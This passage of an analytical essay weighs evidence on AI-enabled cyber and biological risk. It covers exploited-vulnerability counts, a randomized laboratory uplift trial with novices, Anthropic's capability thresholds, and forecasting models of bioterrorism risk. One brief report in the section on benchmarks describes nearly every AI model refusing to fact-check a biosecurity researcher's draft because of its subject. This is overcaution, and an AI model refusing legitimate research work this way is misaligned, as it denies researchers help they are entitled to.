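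In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws, only 10% more than in the previous six months, although publications rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same as in earlier years. He concluded that the evidence so far did not match the hype about AI, but he warned that exploitation often follows publication by months or years. The November count implies another 868 exploited flaws in four and a half months, or more than 190 a month, up from about 80. The share of published flaws that were exploited barely moved because publications grew just as fast. His caution was sensible, although part of the jump may reflect when VulnCheck learned of attacks rather than when they began.

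Other trackers count far fewer exploited flaws, but most also show an increase. The Record reports that Google's researchers counted 141 between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) found that the US government had added 324 flaws to its list of exploited ones by 27 November, up from 224 the year before. Consistent with VulnCheck's quiet first half, the security company Rapid7 (2026) found the number roughly steady, at 40, in the second quarter, even though the number of published high- or critical-severity flaws had doubled in a year.

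None of these figures is the probability that attackers will exploit a particular new flaw. VulnCheck's ratio divides the number of flaws first seen exploited in a period by the number published in that period, and many of the exploited flaws are older. Only 47.7% of the 884 had identifiers from 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%, and that share will rise as attackers exploit more of them.

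The published total has also grown for reasons unrelated to attackers. More organisations can now issue identifiers for flaws, which is largely why Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations have been clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects are receiving sustained scrutiny for the first time. A forecast described in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) predicted that the number of flaws needing urgent repair would stay flat despite the surge. The total has since passed that forecast by more than 30,000, and the growth of the US government's list makes it doubtful that the number needing urgent repair has stayed flat.

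Attackers had exploited 1,363 flaws by mid-November. If exploitation had kept pace with publication since 2025, the total would have been about 1,840. The shortfall suggests that finding flaws was not the only thing holding attackers back. But the number of exploited flaws still rose by half in under a year, which seems unlikely if AI had no effect on the steps after discovery. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to use AI to exploit published flaws quickly than to discover new ones. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, although a large increase in new flaws would lower that figure somewhat even if attackers worked no faster.

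The counts are inconclusive because they leave out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. They also measure flaws, not attacks or losses. A flaw that criminals use against ten thousand companies adds no more to the total than one they use against a single company.

### When defenders use AI too

Leaving defenders out of the analysis normally only loosens an upper bound, as overlooking any other constraint would. Defensive searches for flaws are a partial exception, because publishing a flaw also informs attackers, and the flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a repair and users install it. If AI speeds up discovery and repair doesn't keep pace, some of the defenders' work may make attacks easier.

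Defenders seem to have their own bottleneck in checking and fixing reported flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By early November the project's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Checking reports also takes work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

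These numbers understate what defenders have achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Most of the findings have not helped attackers either, since Anthropic had made only 19.4% of them public, according to VulnCheck. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities and knows of two that attackers have used. More broadly, Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), which is close to the usual rate.

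There is little evidence that defensive searches have made things worse, but also too little to say how much harm they have prevented. The 25%, 50% and 75% reductions that Anterola and colleagues use are arithmetic examples, and nobody has measured the actual reduction. To lower a bound to allow for defensive AI, an analyst would need to know how many repairs reached users before attackers did, and the number of flaws found is a poor substitute.

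## Uplift: measuring what AI adds to a person's ability

Public records of exploited flaws, though imperfect, give analysts some idea of which steps still hold hackers back. Biological attacks are far too rare to provide similar evidence, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether AI makes them easier.

In an uplift study, researchers give some participants an AI model and compare them with a control group that has only ordinary tools, typically the internet. The participants should resemble the attackers the researchers worry about, and they attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills to the dangerous one. The researchers assign participants to the groups at random, because people who chose the AI for themselves might also be more determined or better informed.

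If 10% of the control group and 15% of the treatment group succeed, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. Both figures are useful because a ratio of 3 could mean a rise from 20% to 60% or from one in a million to three in a million.

The early studies tested only planning on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews several, starting with a 2023 exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show what the chatbots added to a search engine. RAND's 2024 study included one, giving some of its 45 participants the internet and the rest the internet plus a language model. The teams with the model did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI then ran a similar test with 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and also found no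 significant difference. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not tested whether anyone could physically build what they had planned.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written questions. METR (2026), written by a co-author of the trial described below, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model would help a beginner do laboratory work.

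*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on that question up to then. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour class on using AI. Then 76 of them used the internet alone, while 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests.

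The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do each task and which supplies to ask for. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The five tasks resembled stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless, cannot reproduce by itself, and is easier to make than some that cause disease. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that combining them would not produce anything dangerous.

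Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, before the trial began. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three, and five of the 76 without it did. The table combines their figures with the success rates in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

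| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

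None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This result deserves some caution because leaving out the people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. But the AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, so a real benefit seems likely.

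When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and compared the groups at each one, a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 cases. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets far into a task counts at every step along the way.

The participants' records suggest why AI didn't help more. It gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong. People with AI first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner than those without it, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of what they needed was tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly gain through practice. Video may convey it better than a text conversation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came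 to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

People in the AI group may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. But those who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not noticeably better at growing cells, so lack of use can't easily explain the result.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

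Researchers use a significance test to check whether chance alone could easily have produced a gap like the one they observed. If it could, they have failed to find an effect, but they haven't shown that there is none. A small trial, or one in which hardly anyone succeeds, can miss a large effect.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The true figure was around 6%, and Active Site points out that at that rate one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

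The researchers calculated afterwards how likely the trial was to detect effects of different sizes. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the chance would have been 73%.

The upper end of the confidence interval is therefore the figure to use as a cap on uplift. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of trials. For the core tasks, the interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. If the true rate for beginners with only the internet is 6.6%, AI could have raised it to 13.5%, about double. The upper end for the ratio is higher, at 2.62, because the ratio rises quickly if the true rate without AI is below 6.6%.

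METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 2025 results make an effect of that size unlikely for the models and people tested, but they are compatible with AI having either doubled beginners' chances or reduced them.

Hong and colleagues tried to get more out of the data with a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions and updates them with the data. The model used the results from all five tasks to inform the estimate for each one. It gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it should count for less than the main result, but its upper limits are similar to that result's.

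In their discussion, they describe the 2.6 as an upper bound on the average uplift for a task. Uplift can compound across steps, so the uplift for a whole route could exceed that bound. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three steps by 1.42, given success at the steps before, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. At 2.62 for each step, the figure would be about 18. The bound is easy to mistake for a cap on a whole route because the main result for the core sequence happens to have the same upper limit.

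Researchers can design a trial to put a cap on uplift. Medical researchers do something similar to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an expensive one. They decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, then recruit enough people for the whole confidence interval to fall below that limit if the drugs are equally effective. An uplift trial of this kind would need many more participants than Hong and colleagues had, or tasks at which more beginners succeed.

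Even a narrow interval would apply only to people like those in the trial, with the same models and the same amount of time. According to METR, companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the second arrived only in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

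### Exams, plans and laboratory work

Another trial, in which beginners worked only on a computer, appeared in the same month. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the pair the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI's biological risks empirically. The two trials produced very different results.

In the computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose 4.16-fold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, beginners often scored close to or above human experts. The AI group scored lower than the control group on only one test, which required long written answers about virology (0.53 versus 0.58).

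The control groups in the two trials had similar success rates, about 5% in the computer-based trial and 6.6% in the laboratory trial. AI more than tripled the computer-based rate, but there is no sign that it raised the laboratory rate. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but the computer-based gain is above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval. Using the computer-based result to estimate beginners' success in a laboratory would probably have given a badly wrong answer.

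For written plans, the early studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from AI, but they used much older models. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on plans they wrote with the model's help, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best of these plans was not fully workable, and a person with a plan still has to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge.

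Hong and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, so a high score shows how well a model answers someone who knows what to ask. A beginner may not know the right question or notice that an answer is wrong. If this explanation is right, AI should help trained biologists in the laboratory more than it helps beginners. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested this. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

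Reviewers agree about the gap but differ in how much it reassures them. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that getting information from the models of the time, rather than from the internet, did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Their evidence did not justify so strong a conclusion, because they relied largely on small studies that had found no significant difference and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Several members of the team also worked for AI developers.

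Their other main argument, which holds up better, is that information matters mostly at an early stage and that an attacker also needs materials, facilities and practical skill. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no experiment that had connected better access to information with success at the later stages, and they called for research on every stage.

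*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a later review of biosecurity tests, is mostly about how far their measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Safeguards are a further complication, which Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, came across by accident. Nearly every AI model he asked to check the facts in his draft refused because of the subject. The beginners in the Boston trial used models without the usual classifiers, so they may have received more help than a member of the public would get from the same models. This is a good reason for developers to test a model without its safeguards, since the result shows how much depends on them.

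### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to decide which safeguards a new model needs. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with making existing weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help with making new ones. According to MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of these decisions, a model would cross CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

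In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, as it had with its predecessor, Opus 5, in July. The company doesn't need proof that a model would enable an attack before it treats the model this way and adds safeguards. A trial like the one in Boston would give it little reason to remove them, because the results are consistent with AI having doubled beginners' chances.

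In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its most powerful model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still below the higher threshold. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos.

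The second kind of judgement is harder to defend, because Anthropic has to argue that a model cannot do something, and tests give only a lower bound on capability. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which suggests that a model below the threshold can still add a good deal to the danger.

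MCNAIR reviewed the corresponding decision on Mythos 5.1, which came out in September. It noted that Anthropic's case relied heavily on tests that people have to run, and it called for third-party tests. Both concerns seem reasonable, because studies with human participants are slow and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the verdict.

In his review of the Mythos 5.2 tests, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. But he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden advance before it happened. A developer can see a threshold coming if each model is a little better than the last, but a model that improved abruptly might pass it between one test and the next.

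Trials with people are especially likely to be late. According to METR, the Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Its results came out about six months after the last session. METR proposes running such trials roughly twice a year and using them to check how well benchmarks predict laboratory success. Developers would then rely on benchmarks for the models released in between. But AI already beats experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so a sudden improvement might barely show in the scores.

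METR accepts the delay only where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall them if a trial later finds dangerous uplift.

### One step or the whole route

A government might want to know how much access to a chatbot raises the chance that a small, untrained group will carry out a biological attack. Hong and colleagues measured the effect of access on one part of the route to such an attack, for beginners using mid-2025 models. An analysis of constraints can cover the whole route, from forming the intention to releasing a weapon, but usually without any measurements.

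The trial omits much of what such a group would face. The researchers provided the laboratory and its supplies, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. They received hourly pay for attending and had no reason to hide their work. AI might help a great deal with some of these missing parts and not at all with others. To turn uplift into a yearly risk, the government also needs to know how many groups will try, which a success rate does not measure.

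A list of constraints would include those parts, but the analyst may be wrong about which of them are difficult. The control group in Boston, for example, measured how hard the work was without AI. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that people using only the internet would succeed at growing cells 53% of the time, at assembling DNA 58.5% and at producing a virus 42%. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%, so the assumptions were about right for growing cells but more than three times too high for the other two tasks.

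More than half of the control group grew cells without a mentor. People traditionally learn this task from one, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so an analyst could reasonably have listed the need for a mentor as a binding constraint on beginners. METR counts the control group's baseline among the trial's most useful results, since people had disagreed widely about what beginners could do.

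The results also show that multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can underestimate the chance of completing every task. For the internet group, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. For the AI group, the product is 2.0%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Success at one task made success at the next more likely, because some participants were better at laboratory work than others and nobody could attempt the virus task before succeeding with cells. The products were therefore not valid upper bounds for either group. The success rate for the hardest task is a valid upper bound, since completing all three tasks includes completing that one. It was 12% for the internet group and 16% for the AI group.

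How much an uplift result should change a bound depends on which constraint the bound is based on. Suppose an analyst caps a group's chance of succeeding by some route at 1% because the group has only a 1% chance of obtaining the materials. If AI doubles the group's chance of doing the laboratory work, the cap stays at 1%, provided that AI doesn't also help with the materials. The true risk may double while staying below the cap, or it may hardly change, depending on whether the groups that can get the materials already have the laboratory skill.

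If the cap comes from the laboratory work itself, it has to change when beginners have AI. Suppose a beginner without AI has a 6.6% chance of completing the work. The cautious cap for beginners with AI is then about 13.5%, the most that the interval for the difference allows if the baseline is right. Using the 5.2% from the trial would be less cautious, as would keeping 6.6% because the difference wasn't significant. For a newer model, the analyst would need another trial or an argument that the model adds no more than the old ones did.

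Both methods can also miss a group that takes a different route. A group that recruits a trained biologist does not need AI to turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, so a limit on beginners' success would not apply to it. The relevant uplift would be what AI adds to the biologist's work.

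## Reference classes: forecasting from how often such events happen

An uplift trial covers only part of the route to an attack. Forecasters who want an estimate for the whole route often start by asking how frequently such attacks have happened.

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that thieves will take a painting from a particular museum next year. The insurer finds 40 thefts in ten years of records for 200 museums, which gives a base rate of 2% per museum per year. It then adjusts for whatever is unusual about this museum, perhaps lowering the estimate to 1.5% because the museum has just replaced its locks. If the insurer had looked only at museums in capital cities, the base rate might have been 5%, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one group to the other.

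The insurer doesn't need to know why thefts are rare, because the 2% already reflects all the reasons. For example, most thieves may lack the skill, the nerve or a buyer for a famous painting.

### Disagreements over epidemics

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how forecasters handle the same choice with much larger harms. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about catastrophes over the coming decades. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other 80 were experts, including 14 on biological risk. They forecast individually, then discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade one another.

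One question was whether a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the teams put the base rate of such epidemics at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, most often 0.3% to 0.35%. They disagreed about how far back to look and which events to count, and many doubted the figures for epidemics that happened centuries ago. A short period resembles the present more closely but contains very few such epidemics, while most of those in a longer period struck people who had no antibiotics or vaccines.

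Small differences in a yearly rate make a large difference to the chance over several decades. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a rate of 0.1% gives about a 7.5% chance of at least one such epidemic, and a rate of 0.5% gives about 32%. The most common rates give 20–24%.

Few forecasters stopped at the base rate. The median superforecaster gave 3.6%, roughly a sixth of what the usual base rate implied, and the median biological-risk expert gave 8.1%. Their reasons for going lower were mostly better medicine, vaccines and disease surveillance. One team added that many of history's worst epidemics happened when a disease reached a population that had never been exposed to it, which is less likely now that the world is so connected. Others thought that travel, ageing populations and changes in land use had raised the risk. Forecasters often listed such considerations without saying how much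 weight each deserved. The superforecasters' adjustment changed the answer more than switching from the lowest base rate to the highest would have.

Biological weapons were harder to forecast because there was hardly any history to start from. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed and successful uses, or also attempts, suspected uses and cases in which someone might have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most counted only events that met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most of these questions. The exception was the question about a state's use of biological weapons causing at least 1,000 deaths, for which they usually counted Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War.

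A risk can be substantial even if the event has never happened, so a base rate of zero can't be the final estimate. An event with a 3.7% chance of happening each year still has a 5% chance of not happening for 80 years. Eighty years without the event is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk much above 4%, but it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

The institute also asked about deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. These are the medians after the tournament:

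| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological-risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups almost agreed about the natural catastrophe, for which past events give some guidance, but their estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of a hundred. The experts' figures deserve some caution, because only seven of the 14 answered the final survey and the institute had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk.

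The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for non-state actors. Yet they gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. The second question covered a longer period and included accidents, which may explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. This kind of gap is easy to miss in an overall forecast because forecasters don't have to say how the event would happen.

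### Forecasts that depend on AI

Records from before AI can't show what AI will change, so the institute asked people to forecast it. In the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. They asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, both in general and on the assumption that AI had reached some level of ability.

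The median expert put it at 0.3%. Tournament teams used a similar base rate for natural epidemics, but counted only epidemics that would kill several hundred times as many people. The experts' estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other 12 capabilities in the survey raised it by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

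Someone told to assume that AI will pass a difficult test by early 2026 may conclude that AI is advancing faster than expected in every respect, and raise the estimate partly for that reason. The increase is then easy to mistake for the effect of the capability alone.

The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safety training, and if major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But this forecast assumes both measures are in place, so we can infer little from it about a world in which anyone can download a capable model's weights.

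The forecasts of AI progress were out of date almost at once. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. By the median expert's estimates, the yearly risk would then have been about 1.5%.

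A later survey found no sign of such a jump. In the second half of 2025 the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 0.3%, the same as before AI had passed the virology test. Only half of the forecasts fell between 0.005% and 1%. The two surveys had different participants, and developers had by then added safeguards to some models, which may explain the lower forecast. People may also have found the test result less alarming once it had happened than when they had to imagine it. In either case, the 1.5% is a doubtful guide to how much the risk rose.

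The later survey was meant mainly to collect predictions for the Boston laboratory trial before anyone knew its results. Forecasters expected AI to help beginners a good deal, but it made no significant difference. The superforecasters came closest, predicting that 8% of the internet-only group and 16% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%, though the groups were small. So forecasters had underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. The first error may have led them to underestimate the risk and the second to overestimate it, and nobody knows how far the two cancel out.

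Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in beginners' success only about doubled the estimated risk. That makes sense if most of the risk comes from accidents, states or trained scientists, or if beginners who can do the laboratory work would still face other obstacles.

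### From a trial result to a yearly risk

An overall forecast like this doesn't show which obstacles the forecaster considered. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by GovAI, lists each obstacle separately. Its model combines all three approaches by breaking the route to an attack into constraints, using reference classes to estimate several of them, and defining AI's contribution by what an uplift trial might find.

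The model covers one scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, build and release a virus that kills more than 10,000. It leaves out accidents, larger groups and all other weapons. Its results can't be compared directly with the institute's 0.3%, which covers every human cause but only epidemics at least ten times as deadly.

Righetti identified three technical barriers from interviews and published work. An attacker has to know of a virus that would spread, have the laboratory skill to make it, and obtain materials and work for months without anyone intervening. He rates the first two as hard and the third as medium. Many of the experts he interviewed stressed that no single barrier stops every attempt, and that removing one would not make success certain. The scenario as a whole may therefore have no single binding constraint,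 which is a good reason to estimate several.

The model multiplies six numbers. Righetti estimates most of them separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else who could afford the equipment. The last column shows what changes if AI greatly improves both laboratory skill and planning, before any new safeguards:

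| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | With AI, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 40%, 11%, 1% |
| Share who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% | Unchanged |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.06, 0.02 |
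| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

For the PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At a yearly rate of 0.3 attempts per million people, the chance that one of them tries in a given year is 0.6%. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.12% a year. The same calculation gives 0.03% for the science graduates and 0.01% for the others. The total is 0.16%, close to Righetti's published figure of 0.15%, which has a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

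With AI, the three groups contribute 0.24%, 0.69% and 0.21%, which add up to about 1.1%. Righetti's published figure is 1.05%, which he usually rounds to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to about 13%. The sum needn't match this exactly, because he ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every parameter from its range, and reported the median result. The median of many products generally differs from the product of the best guesses, and he also rounded those guesses.

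The third row needs care, because the report labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". That can't be right. It would mean that trained biologists get caught more than twice as often as amateurs, whereas Righetti argues that they are better at overcoming such obstacles. A more detailed table calls the same figures success rates. The arithmetic agrees with that table. If 26% of science graduates and others get through, and 67% of PhDs, about 124,000 people could carry out an attack today and 1.1 million could with AI. The published totals are 89,000 and 981,000. If those percentages were the shares who fail, the totals would be about 306,000 and 3.1 million, and the yearly risk with AI would be 2.7%. (The report's summary has 33% where its main tables have 26%, which changes the results much less.)

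The median may also be a poor choice for a reader who needs one number for the risk. If two equally plausible theories put a yearly risk at 0.1% and 10%, it makes sense to act as if the risk were about 5%, the average. The higher figure accounts for nearly all of that average. Righetti's range with AI extends much further above 1% than below it, so the average of his simulations is probably more than 2%.

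### What AI changes in the model

In Righetti's estimate, AI has its effect mainly by improving laboratory skill. He supposes a future trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work, raising their success rate from 1% to 11%. He also doubles the rate for PhDs, because an AI system that good would presumably help them too.

He also doubles the share of non-PhDs who would try in a given year, because people may be more willing to attempt something that looks achievable. This is a guess about motives, and it accounts for nearly half of the increase in yearly risk. With the rounded inputs, better laboratory skill alone raises the risk from 0.16% to about 0.7%, and the extra willingness raises it to 1.1%.

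Righetti keeps the rate for practical obstacles the same even though the scenario assumes that AI helps with planning. Today, a beginner who masters the laboratory work is probably unusually capable, and so more likely than most to cope with the rest. Righetti had raised his estimates for beginners for that reason, hoping to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. If AI helps more ordinary people get through the laboratory stage, those who complete it will be less exceptional. He assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

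AI increases the number of capable people about elevenfold, but the risk only about sevenfold. Most of the added people aren't biologists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely than biologists to try. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk in the baseline, but only about a fifth with AI.

In a second scenario, AI or another technology also weakens the remaining barrier by helping someone identify a more dangerous virus. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the average death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. An analyst who looked only at the yearly probability, which rises to just 1.3%, would miss most of the increase in expected deaths, from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

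The 20% is also the hardest figure for an outsider to check, because it relies heavily on private conversations with experts. Righetti withheld some details that might help an attacker.

### Where the inputs come from

Several of the model's constraints are themselves forecasts from reference classes. To estimate how many people would overcome the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at how often three very different kinds of plot succeeded. Of 32 known plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured their target, a success rate of 6%. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, or 78%. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, individuals succeeded 26% of the time. He treats the first two rates as lower and upper limits, because presidents are exceptionally well protected and the thieves were well resourced. This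 is a sensible way to use reference classes that don't quite fit, but the limits are so far apart that the estimate still depends mostly on judgement.

Patience is also a constraint, and he had more evidence about it. Bomb plots and other terrorist preparations suggest that about half of the people still trying drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would put in three and 8% would put in a year. As a check, he looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. In the institute's survey, most of the success that forecasters expected from science graduates came from the few who would persist for at least a year. AI would therefore have the largest effect if it shortened the work enough for less patient people to finish.

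The number of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti counts about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years, but his figure of 0.03 per million a year implies 0.6 attempts a year among 20 million graduates, or 18 in 30 years. Some attempts never become public. For one poison, public reports suggest about 0.3 US incidents a year, but some experts told him the true number of people with such intentions was above ten. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a quiet period may not last.

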